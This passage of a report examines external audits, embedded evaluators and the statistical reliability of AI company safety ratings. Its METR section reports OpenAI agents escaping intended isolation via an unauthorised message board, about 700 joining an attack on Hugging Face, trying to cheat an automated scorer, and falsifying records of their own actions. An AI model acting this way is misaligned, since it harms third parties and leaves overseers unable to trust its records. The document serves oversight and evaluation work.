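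The auditor mainly assesses whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, publish reports on new models, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough power. But the Act sets no level of acceptable risk, so the audit mostly checks whether the company keeps its commitments and will reveal much less about whether those commitments are effective.

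The Act deals with some of the conflicts of interest described above. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. The audit provision requires no cooling-off period and does not stop a company from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. In the earlier example, the company could pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire someone else the next year, so the auditor would still expect to lose $400,000.

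Auditors will get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Strict limits on notes would protect secrets but make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's reasoning later. The Act refers only to "materials", so a company and its auditor might disagree about whether the auditor can interview staff or test a model.

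Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

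The state has no explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Officials can ask for the report, but the company may make the same kinds of redactions in their copy. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, because another provision exempts any the state holds from freedom of information requests. Giving the Attorney General an explicit right to read the full report would be a simple improvement, since a company that redacts its own audit report has an interest in interpreting "trade secrets" broadly.

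### Promises to let evaluators in

Companies have promised some outside scrutiny before the Illinois audits begin. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Both descriptions would fit either a thorough annual audit or a few weeks of testing by a small research group.

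Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who see only the final version of a model miss dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally. Apollo Research hopes to do this work itself, but the argument is sound. For example, the OpenAI incident that METR investigated involved agents that were still being tested.

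The table compares some of the main arrangements with the Illinois audit.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Compliance with the Act's framework section | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Company publishes a summary and redacted report |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | METR publishes without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
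| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | More limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, periods and claims; staff whom OpenAI authorises | Two public reports; OpenAI can limit the evidence in them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site | Findings for the company and the public |

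METR has the strongest position of these outsiders. Six of its employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and CNA reports that they can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. An unreasonable redaction may therefore embarrass Anthropic even if the content stays secret. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, though Anthropic may move it to a higher tier after the current review.

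OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months at the company. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees the team may talk to, though the team can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold data just because they are unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of the company's internal tests.

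The most restrictive term bars Apollo Research from publishing what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently, according to terms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an engineer said that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend, Apollo Research would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report this. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing rumours, but it also weakens one of the best ways to learn about problems that were never officially recorded. Apollo Research can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

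Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The published terms support this criticism, since an employee in a risk team would not normally need the company's permission to quote a colleague in a report. METR will have more freedom than Apollo Research to set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour), but it will be limited to that run and the agreed access.

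Some of the other partners are less clearly independent. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, to evaluate it. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest", so it's uncertain whether it would allow such a relationship.

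OpenAI's fourth partner, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of AI models, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit.

Even fully independent evaluators may have too much to examine. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people can still investigate a few important questions well if they choose the questions and nobody presents their work as a check of the whole company.

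### METR's investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with the company, mostly about what the agents did, why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI requested the question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

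METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Without the credits, the team could hardly have analysed so much data in so little time. An auditor completely independent of the company would need a large budget for computing as well as salaries.

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat on the test. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records and expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

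Access made a large difference to these results. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such records are useful for studying the attack but can't show how typical it was, because agents that stayed out of it are less likely to be included. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records, including some the team already had, of agents that had used the message board. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the report would have been much less reliable.

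To check whether the records were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, a sample of that size could only have shown with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of messages came from missing agents. The check also couldn't detect conversations outside the board, although METR's other searches suggested that these were a small minority.

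METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. It had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't rule out that agents had altered some records. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on one of OpenAI's models to analyse it. This model made errors that they sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but saw only the data the company gave them.

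The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix the problem, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not establish whether OpenAI followed its safety framework. According to The Decoder, shortly before METR agreed terms with OpenAI, it had proposed that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of serious incidents and be able to run the models involved and examine training data. METR's team at OpenAI had much less freedom than it had proposed.

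### METR's reviews of Anthropic

At Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on site for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with at most 18 days on site at OpenAI. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It again received free use of the company's models but no payment.

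METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because faster progress means that dangerous abilities may arrive before the company has prepared safeguards. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

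Some of the evidence was subjective. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this figure comes from interviews and informal polls. People often misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. The test scores are more objective, but their meaning depends on which models are compared. When METR included other developers' models in its analysis, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

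Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

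Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. This is a plausible reason to withhold the details from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a second qualified reviewer who has signed the same confidentiality agreement and could test whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

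As part of the same project, METR carried out something close to an adherence review of the section on the dangers of automating AI research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR read a private version of the report along with other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

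These two findings are compatible, because a company can set an early-warning threshold well below the point of serious danger. But someone who read only that the risk was low would not learn that Anthropic might have missed one of its own warning signs.

METR published this review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date its finding applies to. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

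## Measuring whether the grades are reliable

METR and Anthropic studied much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. Two experts grading the same safety frameworks will also disagree in places. If the organiser measures these disagreements, readers can tell which gaps between companies' grades deserve attention and which could be due to chance.

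### How far two graders agree

Suppose two experts grade five frameworks on the same criterion, with an A worth 5 points and an F worth 0.

| Framework | First expert | Second expert | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B (4) | C (3) | 1 |
| 2 | C (3) | C (3) | 0 |
| 3 | C (3) | D (2) | 1 |
| 4 | D (2) | D (2) | 0 |
| 5 | E (1) | F (0) | 1 |

They gave the same grade to two of the five frameworks, so their exact agreement is 40%. This figure understates how close their grades are, since they never differ by more than one grade. Exact agreement can also overstate reliability. If two experts each give Ds to a random 90% of companies, they will agree at least 81% of the time by chance.

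Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff devised, deals with both problems. It compares the graders' disagreement with the amount chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agreed no more than they would by chance.

On an interval scale, which treats the steps between grades as equal, the calculation uses squared differences. A disagreement of two grades therefore counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The squared differences in the table average 0.6. To find the chance level, mix all ten grades together and take the average squared difference between any two of them. The ten grades have a mean of 2.3, and their squared distances from it add up to 12.1, so this average is 2 × 12.1/9 = 2.69. Alpha is then

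1 − 0.6/2.69 = 0.78.

Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. The two experts' alpha falls just inside the tentative range.

An organiser who publishes an alpha should say how the calculation measures the distance between grades. The same ten grades give an alpha of only 0.25 if all disagreements count equally, so that B against C is as bad as A against F.

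Alpha also depends on which companies are graded. Without the fifth framework, which both experts thought poor, alpha falls from 0.78 to 0.50 because the four remaining frameworks are harder to tell apart. In the Future of Life Institute's index, four of the nine companies have no framework, and reviewers can easily agree to grade those low. Alpha for all nine could therefore be high even if the reviewers couldn't agree on whether Anthropic's framework was better than OpenAI's. Calculating alpha for only the five companies with frameworks would be more informative.

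### Strict graders and vague questions

The second expert in the table never gives a higher grade than the first, and grades 0.6 of a grade lower on average. Adding 0.6 to all of the second expert's grades would raise alpha to 0.90. The two experts largely agree about which frameworks are better, and disagree mostly about how harshly to mark.

Real panels show the same pattern. *FUSE* (2026), a study of how to test language models for dangerous capabilities, had three experts score a sample of results on a 100-point scale. On one set of items, two experts averaged about 62 and 63, while the third averaged 51. The third also scored in steps of five and, on another set, never used the top of the scale. The experts' scores still had alphas of 0.80 and 0.82 because they largely agreed on which results were worse.

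Differences in graders' strictness lowered agreement more in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), where the task was closer to grading a framework. Six people with legal training judged whether 120 extracts from technical documents complied with the EU's AI Act. Each extract got scores from 1 to 5 from three of them. Their alpha was 0.651, just below Krippendorff's lower limit. One extract, about a credit-scoring system, got a 1 and two 5s.

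Two of the six graders had strong and opposite leanings, and alpha would have been 0.786 without them. Marino and colleagues kept their marks in, because dropping outlying graders after seeing the results makes agreement look better than it was. A safer remedy is to have everyone grade two or three practice frameworks and discuss their differences before the actual grading starts.

Some disagreement between graders comes from the question they are asked. In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance*, a 2026 study of AI systems in local government, two people graded the systems' answers. Their alpha was at least 0.97 for toxicity and for whether the system refused a request, but only about 0.65 for conciseness. Grading a safety framework is more like grading conciseness. Under the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, a C means "notable" room for improvement and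 a D means "major" room, and they expect graders to have most trouble with these middle grades.

### Which assessments publish their agreement

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which measures how much AI companies disclose about their models, does report how often its scorers agreed. It scored ten companies on 100 indicators, each worth 0 or 1, and the scorers agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two graders after correcting for chance, was 0.67. Together, these figures imply that the scorers would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance.

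At that rate, two scorers would differ on about 15 of a company's 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies and found that Amazon's score had fallen by 2 points since 2024 and Anthropic's by 5. If scorers still disagreed about as often as in 2023, drops this small are weak evidence that either company became more secretive. Scorer disagreement is much less likely to explain Meta's drop of 29 points.

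Researchers who assess safety commitments publish less about reliability. Stelling and colleagues revised their scores until disagreements were "minimal", and they report no agreement statistic in their account of the method. A statistic calculated after those revisions would mean little, because the scorers had already worked to reduce their disagreements. Agreement in the last round of a Delphi study means little for the same reason. A useful statistic would compare the scores that two people give before either has seen the other's.

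In SaferAI's assessment, one researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four parts of each framework, and another scored risk governance. A company that combined the best provisions of all twelve frameworks would score highest on governance, at 75%, compared with 39% on risk analysis. Companies may well be better at governance, which other industries have practised for decades, but the second researcher may also have scored more generously. Two colleagues later reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, which may have reduced any difference between the two researchers' scoring.

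SaferAI's scores are unusually easy for outsiders to check because it published its reasons for all 780 of them, with quotations. An outside team could rescore a random 100 using only the criteria and the frameworks, then compare its scores with SaferAI's.

A common way to improve agreement is to ask narrower questions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) breaks the companies' 2023 pledges into 30 indicators, each a word-for-word excerpt, partly to make the scoring less subjective. But narrow questions can measure something less important. Stelling and colleagues admit that their criteria reward a company for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. A company can earn marks for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Two graders would easily agree that the threshold exists, but both would miss that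 it is too high.

### How precise is the AI Safety Index?

Because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot calculate how precise its averages are. For a rough estimate, suppose that all seven reviewers graded every company and that their overall scores for a company had a standard deviation of 0.7, on a scale where an A is 4.0. This is roughly the spread among the legal graders in *AIReg-Bench* on the parts of the AI Act that divided them most.

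The standard error is 0.7/√7 = 0.26. With only seven graders, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.45, so the margin is about ±0.65. Anthropic's score of 2.66 would then have a range from 2.01 to 3.31, and the lower end equals the score of Google DeepMind, which came third.

The margin would be wider for single domains, because not every reviewer graded every domain. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute published a domain grade if at least three reviewers had submitted grades for it. With three reviewers and the same standard deviation, the margin is about ±1.7, so the grade for safety frameworks could have a margin of well over a full letter.

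The index may still be able to separate first place from third despite its margin of ±0.65. The margin mostly reflects differences in how strict the reviewers are, and a strict reviewer is strict with every company. In the invented example below, seven reviewers grade two companies.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.67 | ±0.66 |
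| Company Y | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.99 | ±0.62 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.69 | ±0.19 |

The two companies' ranges overlap a good deal, but all seven reviewers scored X higher than Y by similar amounts. The difference between the companies is therefore much more certain than either company's score.

This works only if reviewers largely agree about which company is better. The variance of the difference between two companies' grades is 2*s*²(1 − *c*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the reviewers' grades for each company and *c* is the correlation between the two sets of grades. If *c* is 0.8, the margin for the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is about ±0.41, and Anthropic's lead of 0.65 is convincing. If *c* is 0.5, the margin is ±0.65 and the lead is borderline. Reviewers who care about different things, such as one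 who values disclosure and another who objects to military work, would lower *c*.

The institute has the grades needed to settle this. For each pair of companies next to each other in the ranking, it could publish the average difference in grade with its margin of error, or just the number of reviewers who graded one higher than the other, without revealing who gave which grade.

### What letter grades hide

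OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and 2.28 in July 2026. Because a C+ starts at 2.3, the institute's table shows a fall from C+ to C, with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell more, from 2.08 to 2.01, and so did Alibaba Cloud's, from 0.98 to 0.87, but both companies kept the same letter grade and got no arrow.

A fall of 0.03 could easily have come from changes in the panel or the indicators rather than anything OpenAI did. Two of the eight reviewers left between the editions and one joined. Replacing one member of a seven-person panel with someone a full grade stricter lowers the average by 0.14. The institute also added two indicators, on military use and on serious safety incidents.

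Rounding also affects the grades. The institute appears to round down, and if it rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine companies would get a higher grade. Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+, and the number of companies with an F would fall from three to one. The institute's finding that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, therefore depends on how it rounds. The numerical scores are better than the letters for comparing companies or following one over time.

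### Errors that the whole panel makes

Everything so far assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, so that their errors partly cancel. Shared errors, such as those caused by a faulty grading sheet, don't cancel.

A simple formula gives the number of independent experts to which a panel is equivalent. For *n* experts whose errors have a correlation of *r* with one another, it is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

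With a correlation of 0.5, seven experts count as 7/4 = 1.75 independent experts. Twenty count as 1.90, and no panel at that correlation can count as more than two. Recruiting more than 20 people, as Alaga and colleagues advise, is therefore useful only if those people bring different information and habits of thought. An organiser with money for ten more reviewers might do better to spend some of it on a second source of evidence.

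Shared errors are hard to notice because they don't change the spread of grades. Suppose the visible standard deviation is 0.7, as before, and the reviewers' errors correlate at 0.5. Half of each reviewer's error variance is then shared, and the shared part also has a standard deviation of 0.7. The panel's average would typically be wrong by about 0.75, although the visible spread would imply 0.26. Alpha doesn't reveal the problem either, and may even rise, because a shared mistake about one company makes the reviewers agree about it.

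Some errors that graders share do little harm. If every grader is half a grade too strict with every company, the ranking stays the same. Shared errors that affect only one company are worse, and a mistake in the evidence about that company would cause this kind of error.

An organiser can test for errors in the evidence by having two teams prepare it separately and giving each version to a random half of the panel. If the two halves' grades for a company differ by more than expected from the spread within each half, the difference probably comes from the evidence sheets. The test can't reveal prejudices that both halves share, so the organiser also has to recruit people who start from different views.

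### When rating schemes disagree

If two separate organisations rank companies in the same order, that is some evidence that neither ranking is arbitrary. Five companies with frameworks appear in both SaferAI's and the Future of Life Institute's assessments. SaferAI ranked them Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (16%). The institute's July 2026 ranking was the same, both overall and for safety frameworks, except that Google DeepMind came ahead of Meta.

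The rank correlation is 0.9, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders of five companies would match SaferAI's at least this well. With the institute's December 2025 scores, the correlation is 0.7, and 14 of the 120 orders would match at least that well. Much of the change comes from xAI, which was then only 0.07 points ahead of Meta.

The two schemes are also not independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks, and SaferAI supplied some of the evidence behind them, though the institute's reviewers did the grading. If SaferAI's indicators leave out something important, both rankings will be wrong in the same way.

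The schemes also judged different documents. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, while the institute collected evidence until June 2026, by which time Anthropic had replaced that policy and weakened its promise to pause. Anthropic ranked first in both assessments, which is a little surprising. Either its framework was still the best of a weakening group, as the institute's reviewers seem to have thought, or rankings are a poor way to detect a decline across all companies.

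Other schemes disagree much more. AI Lab Watch put Meta far behind Google DeepMind, while SaferAI rated them almost equally. Research on sustainability ratings, which investors use to judge companies' environmental and social records, helps to explain such gaps. Rating agencies often disagree about the same company. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies and found that 56% of the divergence came from measurement (how agencies assess the same topic), 38% from scope (which topics they cover) and 6% from the weight they give each topic.

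Differences in scope probably explain most of the gap between Meta's grades. SaferAI counts only what a company's framework promises, and Meta's framework describes threats and monitoring in detail. This narrower approach is better suited to readers who want to know about commitments.

SaferAI and the institute's reviewers covered the same four parts of a framework, so their disagreement is more likely to come from measurement. SaferAI's researchers marked Google DeepMind down for phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", while the institute's reviewers credited it for linking its security levels to a scheme from RAND.

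The choice of weights can change the ranking of companies that are nearly tied. SaferAI gives equal weight to its four parts, on which Meta scored 23, 27, 20 and 15, and Google DeepMind 22, 21, 27 and 12. If the third part, risk treatment, counted double, Google DeepMind would overtake Meta, 21.8% to 21.0%. That weighting would be defensible, because risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves. No plausible change of weights would bring Cohere, which scored 8%, near the top.

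Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a firm influenced its scores on particular topics. The same could happen when a reviewer grades a well-liked AI company in several domains. Anthropic leads in five of the institute's six domains, which might reflect its practices, its reputation or both. Having different reviewers grade each domain would help separate these explanations.

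SaferAI ranked G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, third of twelve, and disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. The institute doesn't grade G42, so comparing SaferAI's grades with the institute's index can't show whether that involvement affected the score.

### Grading the same thing twice

To test whether experts would give the same grades again, which comparing two experts can't show, an organiser can ask each one to regrade a few frameworks a month or two later without seeing the earlier grades. The documents must be the same versions, and it helps to change their order. Any changes in the grades, such as a move from C to D, help the organiser estimate how much of the difference between experts comes from inconsistency within each one.

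Successive editions of an index are not a true repeat test. The scores of the institute's top three companies barely moved between December 2025 and July 2026, which suggests that the averages are steadier than a margin of ±0.65 implies. But six reviewers served on both panels, so any lasting bias they had would appear in both sets of scores. Lower in the ranking, DeepSeek fell by 0.55 and xAI by 0.52. Those companies may have become less safe, or their rivals may have raised the reviewers' expectations. Regrading a few of the old evidence sheets alongside the new ones would show whether the reviewers' standard had shifted.

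Wan and colleagues had a similar problem interpreting the fall in the average transparency score from 58 to about 41. They had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies, so the drop reflects changes in the test as well as in companies' behaviour. Cases where a company stopped publishing specific information are more convincing evidence of a decline. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

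Audits are the hardest assessments to repeat, because a second team needs the same confidential access. A company could reduce this burden by having the second team repeat only part of the work. Suppose two teams separately examine the same 20 release decisions and each finds two breaches, but they have only one in common. They agree on 18 of the 20 decisions, or 90%. But because breaches are rare, two teams that each picked two decisions at random would agree on about 82%, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44.

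The overlap can also be used to estimate how many breaches both teams missed. Each team found half of the breaches that the other found. If each catches about half of all breaches, and all breaches are about equally easy to spot, there are probably about four, of which the teams have found three. A single audit would not have allowed this estimate. With numbers this small it is very rough, but it is a good reason to keep looking.

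### Language models as graders

A language model can grade hundreds of documents in an afternoon, so researchers can easily repeat the grading. Marino and colleagues tested ten models on the extracts that their legal experts had marked. They measured each model's agreement with the experts' median mark, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Agreement ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 extracts.

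This doesn't mean that Gemini was a better judge than the lawyers, whose alpha was 0.651, because a median of three marks is less erratic than any one lawyer's mark and so easier to match. The task was also simpler than grading a framework. Another language model had invented the extracts, often following instructions to include a particular breach, and each extract concerned a single article of the Act. A real company tries to make its documents look good, and many of a framework's flaws are omissions.

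The errors tended to be lenient. The o3 mini model gave a higher mark than the median expert on 54% of the extracts and a lower one on 2%. When Marino and colleagues told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less well with the experts on every other measure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than both models, and companies have released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

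Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the GRAIDES study, human and model grades were statistically indistinguishable on six of seven measures, though on at least one measure the model avoided the lowest rating and favoured the middle of the scale. A grader that does this would be of little use for finding frameworks that deserve an F. In *FUSE*, the model put results in much the same order as the experts but gave them different scores.

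*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) used material closer to safety frameworks. It compared a model's ratings of how similar pairs of AI safety documents were on various topics with ratings from three people. The people mostly agreed with one another, but the model's scores differed from theirs by between 1 and 2 points on average, on a five-point scale. An error of that size would turn a B into a C or a D. The study recommends using models to draft summaries and flag differences for people to review.

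Running a model many times won't remove shared error. If ten runs of the same model have errors that correlate at 0.9, they count as only 1.1 independent graders. Models from several developers would be better, though they may have learned similar habits from similar data. Asking Gemini to grade Google DeepMind also creates an obvious conflict of interest. An organiser can check for favouritism by swapping the companies' names in the documents and seeing whether each document's grade changes.

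For now, models are more useful for finding evidence than for grading it. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for companies' disclosures, and the agents found information that people had missed or would have been slow to find. The team still checked every item by hand before it counted towards a score.

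## Comparing grades with what companies did

The experts on a panel can all be wrong, so someone has to compare the grade they gave a company with what the company did, preferably with what it did after they graded it.

### What would show that a grade was right

A panel's expectation that a company will keep its commitments can be checked against what the company does. But some commitments may apply only to models the company has not yet built, and Stelling and colleagues conclude that loose wording makes others hard to check. A good record supports a high grade for adherence, but not for effectiveness.

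Serious failures would be better evidence about effectiveness, but they are rare. Suppose a company with a high grade has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year and one with a low grade has a 6% chance. There is a 66% chance (0.98⁵ × 0.94⁵) that neither has an incident in five years, in which case the record would not show that the experts were right about which company was safer.

A framework is meant to reduce risk, but that effect is the hardest to observe. If nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Even when a company adds a safeguard that clearly works, it might have done so without the framework, to satisfy customers or comply with a law. Most research is therefore about whether companies kept their promises.

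### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated images. Apple joined them in July 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked all 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

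The research team used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). At that rate, two scorers would differ on about seven of a company's 30 indicators. The whole team settled the disagreements by discussion.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator, which is too little to mean much given how often the scorers disagreed. It led Apple by 21 indicators, although Apple had only five months to act before the cut-off and the others had at least 15.

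These percentages reflect the public evidence that the researchers found, not the share of promises that each company kept. A zero means that they found too little public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but some of them may protect their weights well without disclosing how. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure fits its other results. The other five companies each scored at most two of the three points, so the average across all 16 can't exceed 21%.

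Some points were generous. Companies that make no audio or images passed the labelling indicators automatically, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it.

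The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index also ranks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in this order, except that it puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. This is weak support for the index, because four of the 24 possible orders would match at least as well and both assessments reward companies for publishing more. The conduct also came before the grades, so the match doesn't show that the reviewers could predict it.

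The study also doesn't show that the commitments changed what companies did. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they have commercial reasons to advertise that. Wang and colleagues suggest that six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments (60%) had published a framework, according to METR.

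This count depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* leaves out IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Including those two documents would raise the count to 14 of 20, or 70%.

The signatories had also promised to stop if they couldn't keep a model's risks below their thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but only six companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this stricter test, 30% of the signatories had written down what they promised. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded soon after the February 2025 deadline that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the pledge.

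### xAI's missing model card

Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. This case is unusually easy to check, but a grader still has to decide whether the commitment was in force. METR lists xAI's framework as a draft, which xAI could argue isn't binding, and the version the Future of Life Institute graded is dated 20 August 2025, after Grok 4 came out.

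That argument would create another problem for xAI, which had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. If the draft counted as a framework, xAI broke its promise to follow it, and if it didn't count, xAI missed the deadline. The missing card left outsiders with less information for judging whether Grok 4 was dangerous, but it doesn't show that the model was.

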